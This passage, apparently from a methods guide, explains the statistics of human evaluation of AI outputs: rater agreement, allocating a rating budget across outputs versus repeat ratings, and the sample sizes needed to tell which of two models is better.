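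Agreement also falls when an evaluator deliberately picks difficult outputs. For a second study, Nakamura and colleagues selected 20 of the 100 texts in each task: the ten on which language models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. All three human coders had given the same label to 72% of the texts in the original random samples, but to only 61% of the selected texts. For two of the tasks, specialists with doctorates also labelled the selected texts. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts where the models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the ten where the models agreed least.

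Agreement measured on hand-picked difficult outputs will usually be lower than agreement on the full set, and agreement measured on easy outputs will usually be higher. Even with random samples, kappa tends to be lower for a model that rarely gives bad answers than for a mediocre one.

### Low agreement with a usable average, and the reverse

Kappa doesn't show whether the raters' disagreements cancel out. Suppose two raters both accept 80 of 100 answers, both reject 10 and disagree on 10. If each rater accepts five of those ten, both give a score of 85%, and kappa is 0.61. If one rater accepts all ten, the scores are 90% and 80%, but kappa barely changes, to 0.62. An evaluator who wants the average score should look at the raters' separate averages before kappa. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes a similar point, that a correlation of 0.52 doesn't show whether a scorer is 30 points above the human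 scale or 190 below it.

When disagreements do cancel, even poor agreement barely affects the margin. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 answers each get one mark, all from different raters, and 80% of marks are "acceptable". The margin for the full set's score is ±7.7 points with a kappa of 0.8 and ±7.8 with a kappa of 0.2. These are close because output variance and rating noise add up to 0.16 in both cases, and the sample divides both by 100. If people mark all 2,000 answers, only the noise is left, and the margin is ±0.8 points with a kappa of 0.8 and ±1.6 with a kappa of 0.2.

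Low agreement between raters makes verdicts on single answers unreliable far more than it does the overall result. A team that wants to delete bad answers can't rely on one person's rating if kappa is 0.2.

Disagreement between raters can also make an estimate for the full set less accurate when the evaluator uses human marks to correct other judgments, such as a language model's. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, studied Lita, a companion chatbot that kept notes about itself. A software fault had stopped Lita from merging notes that repeated earlier ones. To estimate what share of the notes should have been merged, they had a language model compare the notes, then had two members of the research team mark 100 pairs to measure the model's error rates.

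The two coders agreed on 58 of the 100 pairs, giving a kappa of 0.02 with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.21. The model's own verdicts put the share of redundant pairs at 25.5%. Correcting that figure with the pairs on which both coders agreed raised it to 37.5%, while using one coder's marks alone gave 52.2% and using the other's gave 63.0%. Adjusting for how strict each coder was would not have fixed the estimate, because the coders were applying different ideas of what redundant means. One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, but only nine pairs were on both lists. The 37.5% figure isn't a safe compromise either, since it leaves out the 42 pairs on which the coders disagreed, which were the ones people found hardest.

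High agreement doesn't make ratings valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to measure. If the instructions told raters to accept every answer longer than 50 words, kappa would be close to 1 but the score would be worthless. Raters may also agree because they share a bias. Elangovan and colleagues describe psychological research in which people tend to judge easily read statements as true, so several raters may all accept the same well-written falsehood. Hiring more of the same raters won't fix this, but it may be fixed by asking raters to check each factual claim separately, as Elangovan and colleagues suggest.

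### Error to remove or opinion to keep

How an evaluator should handle disagreement depends on its cause. One view is that each output has a correct mark and a rater who gives a different one has made a mistake. This seems right for a case in *ProactBench* (2026), where eight people compared pairs of chatbot responses and preferred the revised version 79.9% of the time. One of them preferred it 20% of the time and spent a median of 20 seconds on each pair, too little to read two paragraph-length responses carefully. Without that person, the figure was 89.5%. The researchers had set a minimum of 60 seconds in advance, which matters because an evaluator without such a rule could create agreement by removing whoever disagreed.

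If disagreements are mistakes, a majority vote is better than an average of individual marks. Suppose 90% of the answers are acceptable and each rater gets an answer wrong 20% of the time. The average mark comes to only 74%, because the raters wrongly reject nine times as many answers as they wrongly accept. A majority vote of three raters is wrong only 10.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and it gives a score of 82%, which is still too low but much closer to 90%.

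The opposing view is that raters often disagree because they want different things. Hwang and colleagues concluded that this explained much of the variation among their five experts. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete a report was, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims, a difference that a vote would have hidden.

If disagreements are real opinions, a majority vote distorts the score. Take a chatbot for which everyone accepts half of the answers and 60% of users accept each of the others. On average, users accept 80% of what they read. Random samples of raters give these scores, depending on how many people vote on each answer:

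| Raters per answer | Average mark | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 82% |
| 9 | 80% | 87% |
| Very many | 80% | 100% |

The users' opinions are the same in every row. With enough voters the chatbot appears perfect, although users reject one answer in five.

In practice both kinds of disagreement occur together, along with other kinds. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes between real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters choose one option when they think several are reasonable. Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one task's instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

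Having raters mark some answers a second time, without seeing their first marks, helps separate noise from opinion. A rater who contradicts their own earlier marks adds noise, while one who differs from the others in the same way both times probably has a different standard. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* likewise argues that raters of different severity should disagree, and that what matters is each rater's consistency.

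Careful people will still be able to reasonably mark some outputs either way. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range, calculated by counting every ambiguous case first as a "no" and then as a "yes". If 75 of 100 sampled answers are clearly acceptable, 13 are clearly not and 12 could go either way, the sample's score is between 75% and 87%. The sampling margin then widens this range at both ends.

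## Is a fixed budget better spent on more outputs or on more ratings of each?

A team that can afford 300 ratings could have people rate 300 answers once each, or 100 answers three times each. Rating 300 answers is the better choice for estimating the model's average score. Repeated ratings are useful mainly when the team needs to know about individual answers, such as which ones are bad or which ones people disagree about.

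### Why one rating per output gives the most precise average

Call the total number of ratings B, so that B = nK. In the error formula from the last section, differences between outputs contribute (output variance)/n and rating noise contributes (rating noise)/(nK). Replacing n with B/K gives:

variance of the average = (K × output variance + rating noise) / B

The noise part is the same for every K, because 300 ratings contain 300 separate draws of noise however the team spreads them. The output part grows with K, because each repeat rating could have gone to an unrated answer. So K = 1 is best even when raters disagree a lot.

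Suppose people score answers from 1 to 5, and output variance and rating noise are both 0.28. These are the results for 300 ratings:

| Ratings per answer (K) | Answers rated (n) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.101 |

With three ratings per answer, the team would have to buy 600 ratings to match the precision of 300 single ones.

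In the running example, with an output variance of 0.10 and rating noise of 0.06, the margin of error for the full set's score is ±4.3 points with 300 answers rated once and ±6.6 with 100 answers rated three times. If the same three raters give all the ratings, differences in their severity widen these margins to ±7.1 and ±8.7. The error from severity depends on the number of raters, not on how many times each answer is rated, so rating 300 answers once is still better.

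Miller likewise points out that having a model answer the same test questions several times can't reduce the error that comes from differences between questions. Extra ratings of the same output help even less if raters tend to make the same mistake about it. Under the formula in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), four independent votes cut the noise variance to 25% of a single vote's, but four votes with a correlation of 0.5 cut it only to 62.5%.

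Suppose an evaluator wants to pick the better of two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories, here two) by checking them against labels from people. It is usually better to label many items once than to label fewer items several times and take the majority vote, even though a majority vote corrects mistakes instead of averaging them in. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that single labels give the best chance of picking the right classifier when the budget is large enough. They also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller samples, and one label per item was consistently best.

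A rough calculation shows why. If each label is right 80% of the time, wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers to 60% of its true size. The majority of three labels is right 89.6% of the time and preserves 79% of the gap, which is 1.32 times as much. Labelling three times as many items once each instead cuts the random error by a factor of √3, about 1.73, which is a larger gain. The theorem fails if labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if taking a majority improves the labels in a way that favours the better one, or if unlabelled items are expensive.

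### When to pay for repeats

Outputs can be expensive before anyone rates them. An AI agent may run for hours to produce one, or an expert may have to write separate scoring criteria for each case. If the budget has to cover this preparation too, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives:

best K = √[(cost of preparing an output / cost of one rating) × (rating noise / output variance)]

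If each output costs $20 to prepare and $2 to rate, and the variances are those of the running example, the best number of ratings per output, K, is 2.4. For the same money, two or three ratings per output would make the margin of error about 6% narrower than one would. With these variances, a second rating is worth its cost only when preparing an output costs more than about 3.3 times as much as rating it once.

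A team can also run out of new answers to rate. If the chatbot has given only 150 answers and the team can afford 300 ratings, the second 150 ratings can only go to answers that already have one. Rating each answer twice instead of once narrows the margin from ±3.9 points to ±2.8, leaving severity aside.

Repeat ratings also help when rating errors push the score in one direction. In the last section's example, where raters got 20% of answers wrong, a majority of three raised the score from 74% to 82%, closer to the true 90%. This is consistent with Dorner and Hardt's theorem, which is about which classifier is better, not how good either one is. If an expert can check enough answers to establish the 20% error rate, the team can correct the score instead: (74% − 20%) / 60% = 90%.

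The most common reason for repeats is that each output's own score matters, perhaps because the team will delete the bad answers or use the scores to test an automatic judge. The relevant quantity is then reliability, the share of the variance in the outputs' scores that comes from real differences between outputs. If ρ₁ is the reliability of a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K ratings:

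reliability of K ratings = Kρ₁ / [1 + (K − 1)ρ₁]

In the running example, ρ₁ is about 0.62, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.83 for three ratings and 0.94 for ten. More subjective qualities need more ratings. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively language models draw, aims for a reliability of at least 0.75 for each drawing. In its plan, people rate a pilot batch of 30 drawings, and the low end of the plausible range for ρ₁ then determines K. That calls for 12 ratings of each drawing's creativity and 8 of its recognisability, so it collects 12 of each. With 3,000 drawings, that makes 36,000 ratings per question.

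### An experiment with professional translators

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) compared single and double rating using real human ratings. The study took 181 English documents from a 2022 translation competition, with German translations from 15 sources and Chinese translations from 13 (all AI systems except one human reference in each language). Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation, and a formula scored each segment, usually one sentence, by the number and seriousness of its errors. This produced nearly 140,000 segment ratings.

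Riley and colleagues had three ratings of every output, so they could simulate cheaper studies by using only some of the ratings. They wanted a design that would produce the same ranking of systems if someone repeated the study, and they measured this with the stable ranking probability. They compared pairs of simulated studies with the same design. The second study confirms the first if every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first study appears in the same order in the second, whether or not the second study's differences are significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of these comparisons in which the second study confirms the first. The measure is strict because a single reversed pair counts as a failure. Riley and colleagues preferred it to ordinary correlations, which mostly reflect the easy pairs that almost any study orders correctly.

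In both languages, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating n/2 documents twice, which takes the same number of ratings. Differences between documents were evidently a bigger source of error than differences between raters.

A stable ranking isn't necessarily correct, since a design could produce the same wrong order every time. Riley and colleagues had at most three ratings of each translation, so they couldn't test larger values of K. They also warn that the results may not carry over to raters who are less familiar with the task. They cite Graham, Baldwin and Mathur (2015), who needed at least 15 ratings from non-expert crowd workers to score a single segment accurately.

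### Which rater gets which outputs

An evaluator who compares models with one rating per output still has to decide which raters score which model. Suppose three people rate one chatbot's answers and three others rate a second chatbot's. If rater severity has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the last section, differences in severity alone give the gap between the two chatbots' scores a margin of error of ±8 points. If the same three people each rate equal shares of both chatbots' answers, their severity cancels out of the gap.

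Riley and colleagues simulated studies that assigned translations to raters in three ways. The first had no restrictions, so a lenient rater might happen to get most of one system's output. The second gave each rater the same number of translations from every system, though not necessarily of the same documents. The third gave all the translations of a document to the same rater. The third roughly doubled stability for English to German compared with the first, and it generally did better than the second. It also cancels out preferences that depend on the text, such as a rater's strictness about style in one kind of document.

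Later work has adopted similar designs. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) followed Riley and colleagues' approach and had the same three translators rate each translation under all three rating methods it compared. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) is about spending more of the budget on the strongest models, but still recommends comparing models on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

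For German, rankings were more stable when all raters did equal shares of the work, but for Chinese they were more stable when a few raters did most of it. Riley and colleagues traced this difference to how the raters disagreed. Pairs of Chinese raters agreed more than German pairs on how the systems ranked over all the documents they shared (a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.69), but less on single documents (0.29 compared with 0.40). Chinese raters therefore produced similar rankings when they scored many documents, but might not when they scored only a few.

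Riley and colleagues still recommend giving raters equal shares of the work, along with clear instructions and training to reduce disagreement on single documents. Equal shares are clearly better for estimating the average score of one chatbot. If one of three raters does 80% of the work and the others do 10% each, the standard error from differences in rater severity is 4.1 points, compared with 2.9 when the shares are equal.

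An evaluator can also adjust for raters' severity after collecting the ratings. Of the several methods Riley and colleagues tried, the best was to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores and divide by the rater's standard deviation. This helped most in badly designed studies, where raters had very unequal workloads or got different mixes of systems. In studies that already followed the other recommendations, the gain was sometimes small, so they recommend it only weakly. Because the adjustment sets every rater's average to zero, the results can show which chatbot is better but not what share of its answers people accept.

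If every output is rated only once, the team can't directly measure how much raters disagree. Having a second person rate a small share of the outputs fixes this with little loss of precision. In the running example, the team could use its 300 ratings to rate 240 answers once and another 30 twice, and the margin would grow only from ±4.3 points to ±4.5.

### The case for many ratings of each output

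Research on more subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic, has led to nearly the opposite advice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that even 5 to 10 ratings per item were too few for many metrics, and suggested that as many as 100 could make comparisons between models more sensitive. A follow-up, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), looked for the smallest total number of ratings that could reliably distinguish two models. For every dataset, at least one metric needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, and these smallest totals almost always involved more than 10 ratings per item.

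Both groups used simulations, because hardly any datasets have enough ratings of each item to test large values of K. Pandita and colleagues used real datasets to estimate how the split of people's responses varies between items. For each simulated item, the program picks the share of people who would give each response, then draws K human responses using those shares. Model A's K responses are drawn from the same shares, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's are drawn from a mixture of the human shares and random ones, with the random part making up 30% in the main results.

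The program then measures how much closer model A is to the human responses than the other model is. To find out how often chance alone would produce such a difference, it repeats the simulation with the two models' responses randomly mixed. Pandita and colleagues did this for budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and for values of K from 1 to 500.

One of their metrics, accuracy, is how often a model's most common response matches the most common human response. Another, total variation, compares the full split, so a model that answers "toxic" 90% of the time is wrong about a comment that only 60% of people call toxic. The table gives the smallest budget that separated the models on each metric, and the K that worked best with that budget:

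| What people judged | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: best K | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: best K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Point of view in tweets about jobs | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
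| Job changes in tweets, 12 possible responses | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best in four of the five datasets, so the advice to use more than 10 ratings per item comes largely from the other metrics. Results were mixed for two of these, a count of the items on which each model came closer to people and a second measure of distance between splits. Homan and colleagues also found that the answer depended on the metric. When they measured the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean, they needed at least 25 raters for each of 1,000 items, or 25,000 ratings. When they counted which model came closer on each item, more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

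Total variation needs a large K because a few ratings per item can't show how people split, and adding items doesn't fix that. Suppose 60% of people would call a comment toxic, and one model also labels it toxic 60% of the time. A single response from this model differs from a single human rating 48% of the time. A second model that always labels the comment toxic differs only 40% of the time, so it looks better, even over a million similar comments. With 100 human ratings and 100 responses from each model, the first model's share of toxic labels is typically within about 6 points of the human share, while the second model's is about 40 points away.

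But the best values of K for total variation leave room for very few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings with K = 120 covers eight comments, and a budget of 250 with K = 240 covers a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B is slightly wrong almost everywhere. A real chatbot might match people on most questions and fail badly on a few, and a sample of eight questions would probably miss those few.

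The single-tweet result also reflects how the simulator represents that dataset. With the published settings, for nearly every tweet, about 27% of people give the most common response, and this share typically varies by less than half a percentage point between tweets. The simulated tweets are so similar that there is little reason to rate a second one, but real tweets surely differ more.

The best K also depends on whether the evaluator wants to show that two models differ or estimate how much they differ. The values in the table are best for showing a difference. For estimating its size with total variation, K between 1 and 8 gave the narrowest confidence intervals in all five datasets.

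### Simulations that keep track of raters

These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a different person, so they leave out consistent differences between raters, such as severity. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for these differences by resampling real ratings while keeping track of who gave them. In the DICES dataset, all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, so the researchers could compare using the same group of raters for every conversation with drawing a new group for each one.

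For the average distance between the model's and people's responses, keeping the same raters raised the best K from 40 to 100, the largest value tested. For the toxicity comments, which raters had judged in batches of 20, it raised the best K from 9 to 20 and the smallest adequate budget from 500 ratings to 1,000. For accuracy on the same comments, the smallest adequate budget rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, but K = 1 was still best.

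When the metric was accuracy, however, single ratings weren't always best. The best K was 40 for DICES with either method, and 100 for D3code, where the researchers only drew new raters for each item. This seems to conflict with Dorner and Hardt's theorem and with the 2025 simulations. The difference may be partly because K in these simulations is also the number of responses each model gives to an item, so a larger K makes the models' most common responses more stable. In Dorner and Hardt's setup, the classifiers' answers are fixed, so extra labels improve only the answer key.

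The 2026 paper concludes that creators of evaluation datasets should seriously consider having more raters for each item. But when the same group rates everything, as in the DICES simulation, K is also the total number of raters. With K = 1, one person's habits affect every conversation. Some of the benefit of K = 100 could therefore come simply from having 100 people. A team that wants an average score can get that benefit by dividing its outputs among 100 raters, with one rating per output. The study doesn't test this alternative.

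### Choosing between the two kinds of advice

The two lines of research mostly address different questions. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by average score, and every additional document made the average more precise. Homan, Pandita and their colleagues mainly studied how closely a model reproduces the spread of human responses, which requires several ratings of the same item. In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty, two of the researchers behind the 2025 simulations, summarize that work and accordingly recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority and more raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also treats the best allocation as dependent on the objective.

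Everyone accepts half of the answers from the last section's chatbot, and 60% of users accept each of the others, so the average acceptance rate is 80%. A second chatbot has the same average if 80% of users accept each of its answers. Single ratings can't distinguish the two, however many answers people rate. With two ratings per answer, the difference begins to show, because two users will agree on 76% of the first chatbot's answers and 68% of the second's. A team that wants to know how divisive its chatbot is overall therefore needs only two ratings of each answer, or of each answer in a random part of the sample.

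Finding out which answers divide people takes many more ratings of each answer. If 60% of users accept an answer, three raters will all agree about it 28% of the time, which makes it look uncontroversial. With ten raters, that happens less than 1% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, found a similar pattern when training models to predict how people's judgements would split. Each item in the data had 100 human judgements on whether one sentence follows from another. Training on about 10 judgements per item gave 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching the human split, but the models needed 20 to 50 per item to get close to their best at identifying which items people disagreed on. Kohli expects the exact numbers to differ for other tasks.

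Covering more items can be better even when the spread of opinion matters. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a few labels predict the judgements of a whole panel, using conversations that people had labelled for emotion. The first extra label on an item improved the predictions 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second did. With a fixed budget, spreading the labels evenly across items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin.

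One rating per answer is the right default for estimating the chatbot's overall acceptance rate, and that recommendation doesn't depend on these simulations. The evidence for particular larger values of K is much weaker. Pandita and colleagues couldn't afford to check their 2025 recommendations on newly collected ratings, and their weaker model was a randomly altered copy of human responses, not a real AI system. Riley and colleagues used real systems but had too few ratings of each translation to test whether 10 or 20 would help. A team that needs to know how opinion splits on each answer would do better to run a pilot with many ratings of a few dozen answers than to adopt a value of K from a toxicity dataset.

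## How many outputs must be rated to tell which model is better?

A few dozen ratings can be enough if people strongly prefer one model. If two models are close in quality, it can take thousands.

Even equally good models will get different scores by chance. Researchers usually call a gap statistically significant if equally good models would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a significant gap when a real difference of a given size exists. By convention, a study should have at least 80% power. A study's smallest detectable difference is the smallest true difference it has an 80% chance of detecting.

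Suppose people see answers from two chatbots and pick the better one. If the chatbots are equally good, each should win 50% of the time, with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A significant result has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. For 80% of samples to clear that line, the true share of people who prefer the better chatbot, p, has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Solving for n gives:

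n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

If 65% of people prefer one chatbot, a study needs about 85 judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If 55% do, it needs about 780, and if 52% do, about 4,900. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) uses the 65% case to show the effect of a small sample. More than 80% of studies with 100 people would find the preference, but only about 30% of studies with 25 people would. Some researchers aim for a 90% chance, which takes about a third more judgements. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether medical chatbots favour their own answers, needed about 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate at that level.

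*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined how close real contests are, mainly using data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Of 34 pairs of older models with at least 200 votes each, not counting ties, six had a win rate within 10 points of 50%. Three of those six were within 7.2 points, and a 90% chance of detecting a gap that small requires about 500 votes or more. Six pairs are too few to give a reliable percentage, and Lee thinks pairs with clear winners tended to attract more votes. In a similar dataset for computer code, 41% of comparisons were within 10 points.

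These counts leave out ties, which are most common when models are close. In the Arena data, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for the close pairs. At that higher rate, a study that needs 780 decisive judgements has to collect about 990.

Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and then calculating the required sample. If a model wins 56% of 50 pilot judgements, the calculation gives about 730 judgements for 90% power. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 69%. The true rate could be 69%, which takes only about 70 judgements to detect, or 50%, which would mean neither model is better. It is safer to decide in advance what difference would matter and plan a sample large enough to detect it. Card and colleagues similarly recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences.

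### Rating both models on the same inputs

Now suppose raters mark each answer acceptable or not. The chatbot in the running example has a true score of 80%, and a new version has a true score of 84%. If people rate separate random samples of each version's answers, the variances of the two scores add, and the number of answers needed from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

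This comes to 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1344) / 0.04², or about 1,440 answers from each.

In a paired comparison, both versions answer the same questions. A hard or easy set of questions shifts both scores in the same direction, so the difference between them varies less from sample to sample. If the two versions' marks have a correlation of ρ, pairing subtracts 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)) from the sum in square brackets. With ρ = 0.5, the sum falls from 0.294 to 0.148, so about 720 questions are enough and the total number of ratings falls from 2,880 to 1,440.

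The gain comes from the two versions' marks differing on fewer questions. If the marks were unrelated, they would differ on about 30% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, they differ on about 15%, made up of 9.5% where only the new version's answer is acceptable and 5.5% where only the old version's is. McNemar's test, the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no marks, uses only the questions where the marks differ.

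The next table gives the smallest improvement over 80% that a study could detect with 80% power:

| Answers rated from each version | Separate questions | Same questions, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.2 points | 10.1 points |
| 400 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

These figures apply to future questions. If a team only wants to know which version did better on a particular set of 2,000 questions, the finite population correction reduces the number of questions needed from 720 to about 530.

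Some published guides give more optimistic figures. In *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022), the smallest measurable difference between two systems is 13.4 points with 100 human ratings of each, 4.3 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 5,000. For systems that score around 50%, those figures are close to the smallest observed gap that would be statistically significant. A study would detect a true difference of that size only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

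Pairing helps less when ratings are noisy. In the running example, about 62% of the variance in marks comes from real differences between answers. If the noise in one answer's rating is unrelated to the noise in the other's, the correlation between the two versions' marks can't be much above 0.62, even if exactly the same questions are hard for both.

A paired analysis also needs the individual marks, which evaluators often don't publish. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Only the overall scores were public, so it had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. A paired test might therefore have found significant differences between some neighbouring models that the re-analysis couldn't tell apart.

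A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equally good, as Lee stresses. To show that the models are within 3 points of each other, a team needs a confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely between −3 and +3. If both models truly score 80% and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs about 1,870 questions for an 80% chance of getting such an interval.

### What earlier studies could detect

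Card and colleagues surveyed papers in which people rated outputs on a scale, all from EMNLP 2019, a language technology conference. In 41 papers they found 117 comparisons between a new system and the best existing one. People rated 100 outputs or fewer in 69% of these comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. The most common design had three ratings of each output.

To estimate the power of such studies, Card and colleagues fitted mixed-effects models to several large datasets in which many people had rated the same outputs. These models separately estimate how much scores vary between outputs, how much they vary between raters, and how much raters differ in their responses to each system. They then simulated studies with a known difference between two systems and counted how often a significance test detected it.

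Most of the datasets had high variation. With that much variation, a study with three raters and 100 outputs had less than 80% power unless the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With low variation, the same design still had too little power to detect a difference of 0.05. Detecting that difference with 100 outputs took at least 10 ratings per output.

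Card and colleagues concluded that studies needed more outputs and especially more raters per output. This doesn't undermine the previous section's case for single ratings, because the extra ratings in these simulations came from extra raters. Raters differ in how much they prefer one system to another, and pairing doesn't cancel those differences. Suppose the gap raters see between the two versions has a standard deviation of 5 points across raters. The smallest difference that three raters can detect is then at least 8 points, however many answers they mark, while 30 raters can detect one as small as 2.6 points.

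*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) also found low power in comparisons of news summarization systems. Crowd workers checked which facts from reference summaries appeared in 12 systems' summaries of 500 articles. Liu and colleagues grouped pairs of systems by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic measure of how many of the reference's words a summary contains. For pairs 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 20% with 100 articles and 50% with 500. Typical studies at the time used 50 to 100 articles, which gave 80% power only when systems were more than 5 points apart.

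### Exaggerated and reversed differences

When a small study does find a significant difference, it usually exaggerates it. Suppose people rate 100 answers from each version of the chatbot, with different questions for each version. The gap between the scores has a standard error of 5.4 points, so it has to be at least 10.6 points to be significant. The true gap is only 4 points, so any significant result is either far too large or in the wrong direction. About 11% of such studies would find a significant gap, and its average size would be 13 points, more than three times the true gap.

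About 3% of those significant results would favour the worse version. That share grows as the true difference shrinks. If the new version were only 1 point better, about 5% of studies would show a significant gap, and about 30% of those gaps would favour the worse version.

Card and colleagues describe two classifiers that agree on 90% of test items, with one ahead by 2 points. With 500 items, power is 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

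If researchers publish mainly significant results, the small studies that get published will tend to exaggerate the differences between models. The EMNLP survey checked whether smaller studies reported bigger differences. They reported slightly bigger ones, but the pattern was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

Choosing the highest scorer from a group of models also exaggerates how good it is, an effect called the winner's curse. If ten chatbots all have a true score of 80% and people rate 100 separately sampled answers from each, the top score will be about 86% on average. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and found the top model on each draw. They measured how far its score on the draw exceeded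 its score on all 500 tasks, and scaled the result to the full number of tasks.

The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, and the estimated exaggeration was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Computers score these tasks, so the estimate doesn't include the noise that human raters would add.

Xu and colleagues also checked the method on 14 benchmarks, using half of the tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The top model's original score was off by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. A team using human ratings can similarly avoid the problem by choosing the best model on one set of outputs and reporting its score on another.

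### The search for the smallest test set

In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment to find the smallest adequate sample. They had people rank summaries by GPT-4 and two weaker models for 100 articles from each of three news datasets. Then they drew 1,000 samples of 25 and of 50 from each set of 100. Every sample of 50 gave the same winner as the full 100 for every pair of models. They concluded that 50 articles are enough to tell which of two models people prefer.

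That is plausible for big differences. On one dataset, people preferred GPT-4 to one of the other models 79% of the time, and about 20 judgements are enough to detect a preference that strong with 80% power. But people split 54% to 46% between the two weaker models. If each article had one winner, about one in six random samples of 50 from those 100 articles would reverse that result, so it is surprising that none of the 1,000 samples did.

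The experiment also can't show that the full 100 articles gave the right answer. The smaller samples were drawn from the same 100, so they tend to share any chance error in the full set. A 54% win rate from 100 judgements has a 95% interval of 44% to 63%, so people could prefer either model. Shaib and colleagues say that the strength of the preference varied considerably between samples, and they don't settle how many articles are needed to measure it.

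### Rankings of many models

Ranking models requires enough ratings to separate the closest ones. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), where language models judged each other's answers, models next to each other in the ranking generally beat each other about 50% of the time, so they needed the most comparisons.

Leaderboards often calculate rankings from pairwise votes with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model i a strength θᵢ and assumes that:

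probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

The ranking orders models by the strengths that best fit all the votes. Two models can therefore be compared through their results against others, even if they were rarely compared directly. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that these rankings needed many more comparisons to become stable when a large share ended in draws, though that happened less often with generated text than with classification.

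The order of the models can settle before their scores are precise. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports over 120,000 comparisons between seven speech synthesis systems in ten Indian languages, made by more than 1,900 people. About 100 raters were enough to get nearly the same ranking of all seven systems, meaning a rank correlation of at least 0.95 with the full result. With 200 raters, about 1,000 sentences were enough.

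With seven systems, however, swapping two neighbours still leaves a rank correlation of 0.964. A ranking could therefore pass the test with the wrong system in first place. With five systems, a single swap lowers the correlation to 0.90, which may be why five systems needed about 200 raters, twice as many as seven did. (The stable ranking probability from the previous section would count such a swap as a failure.)

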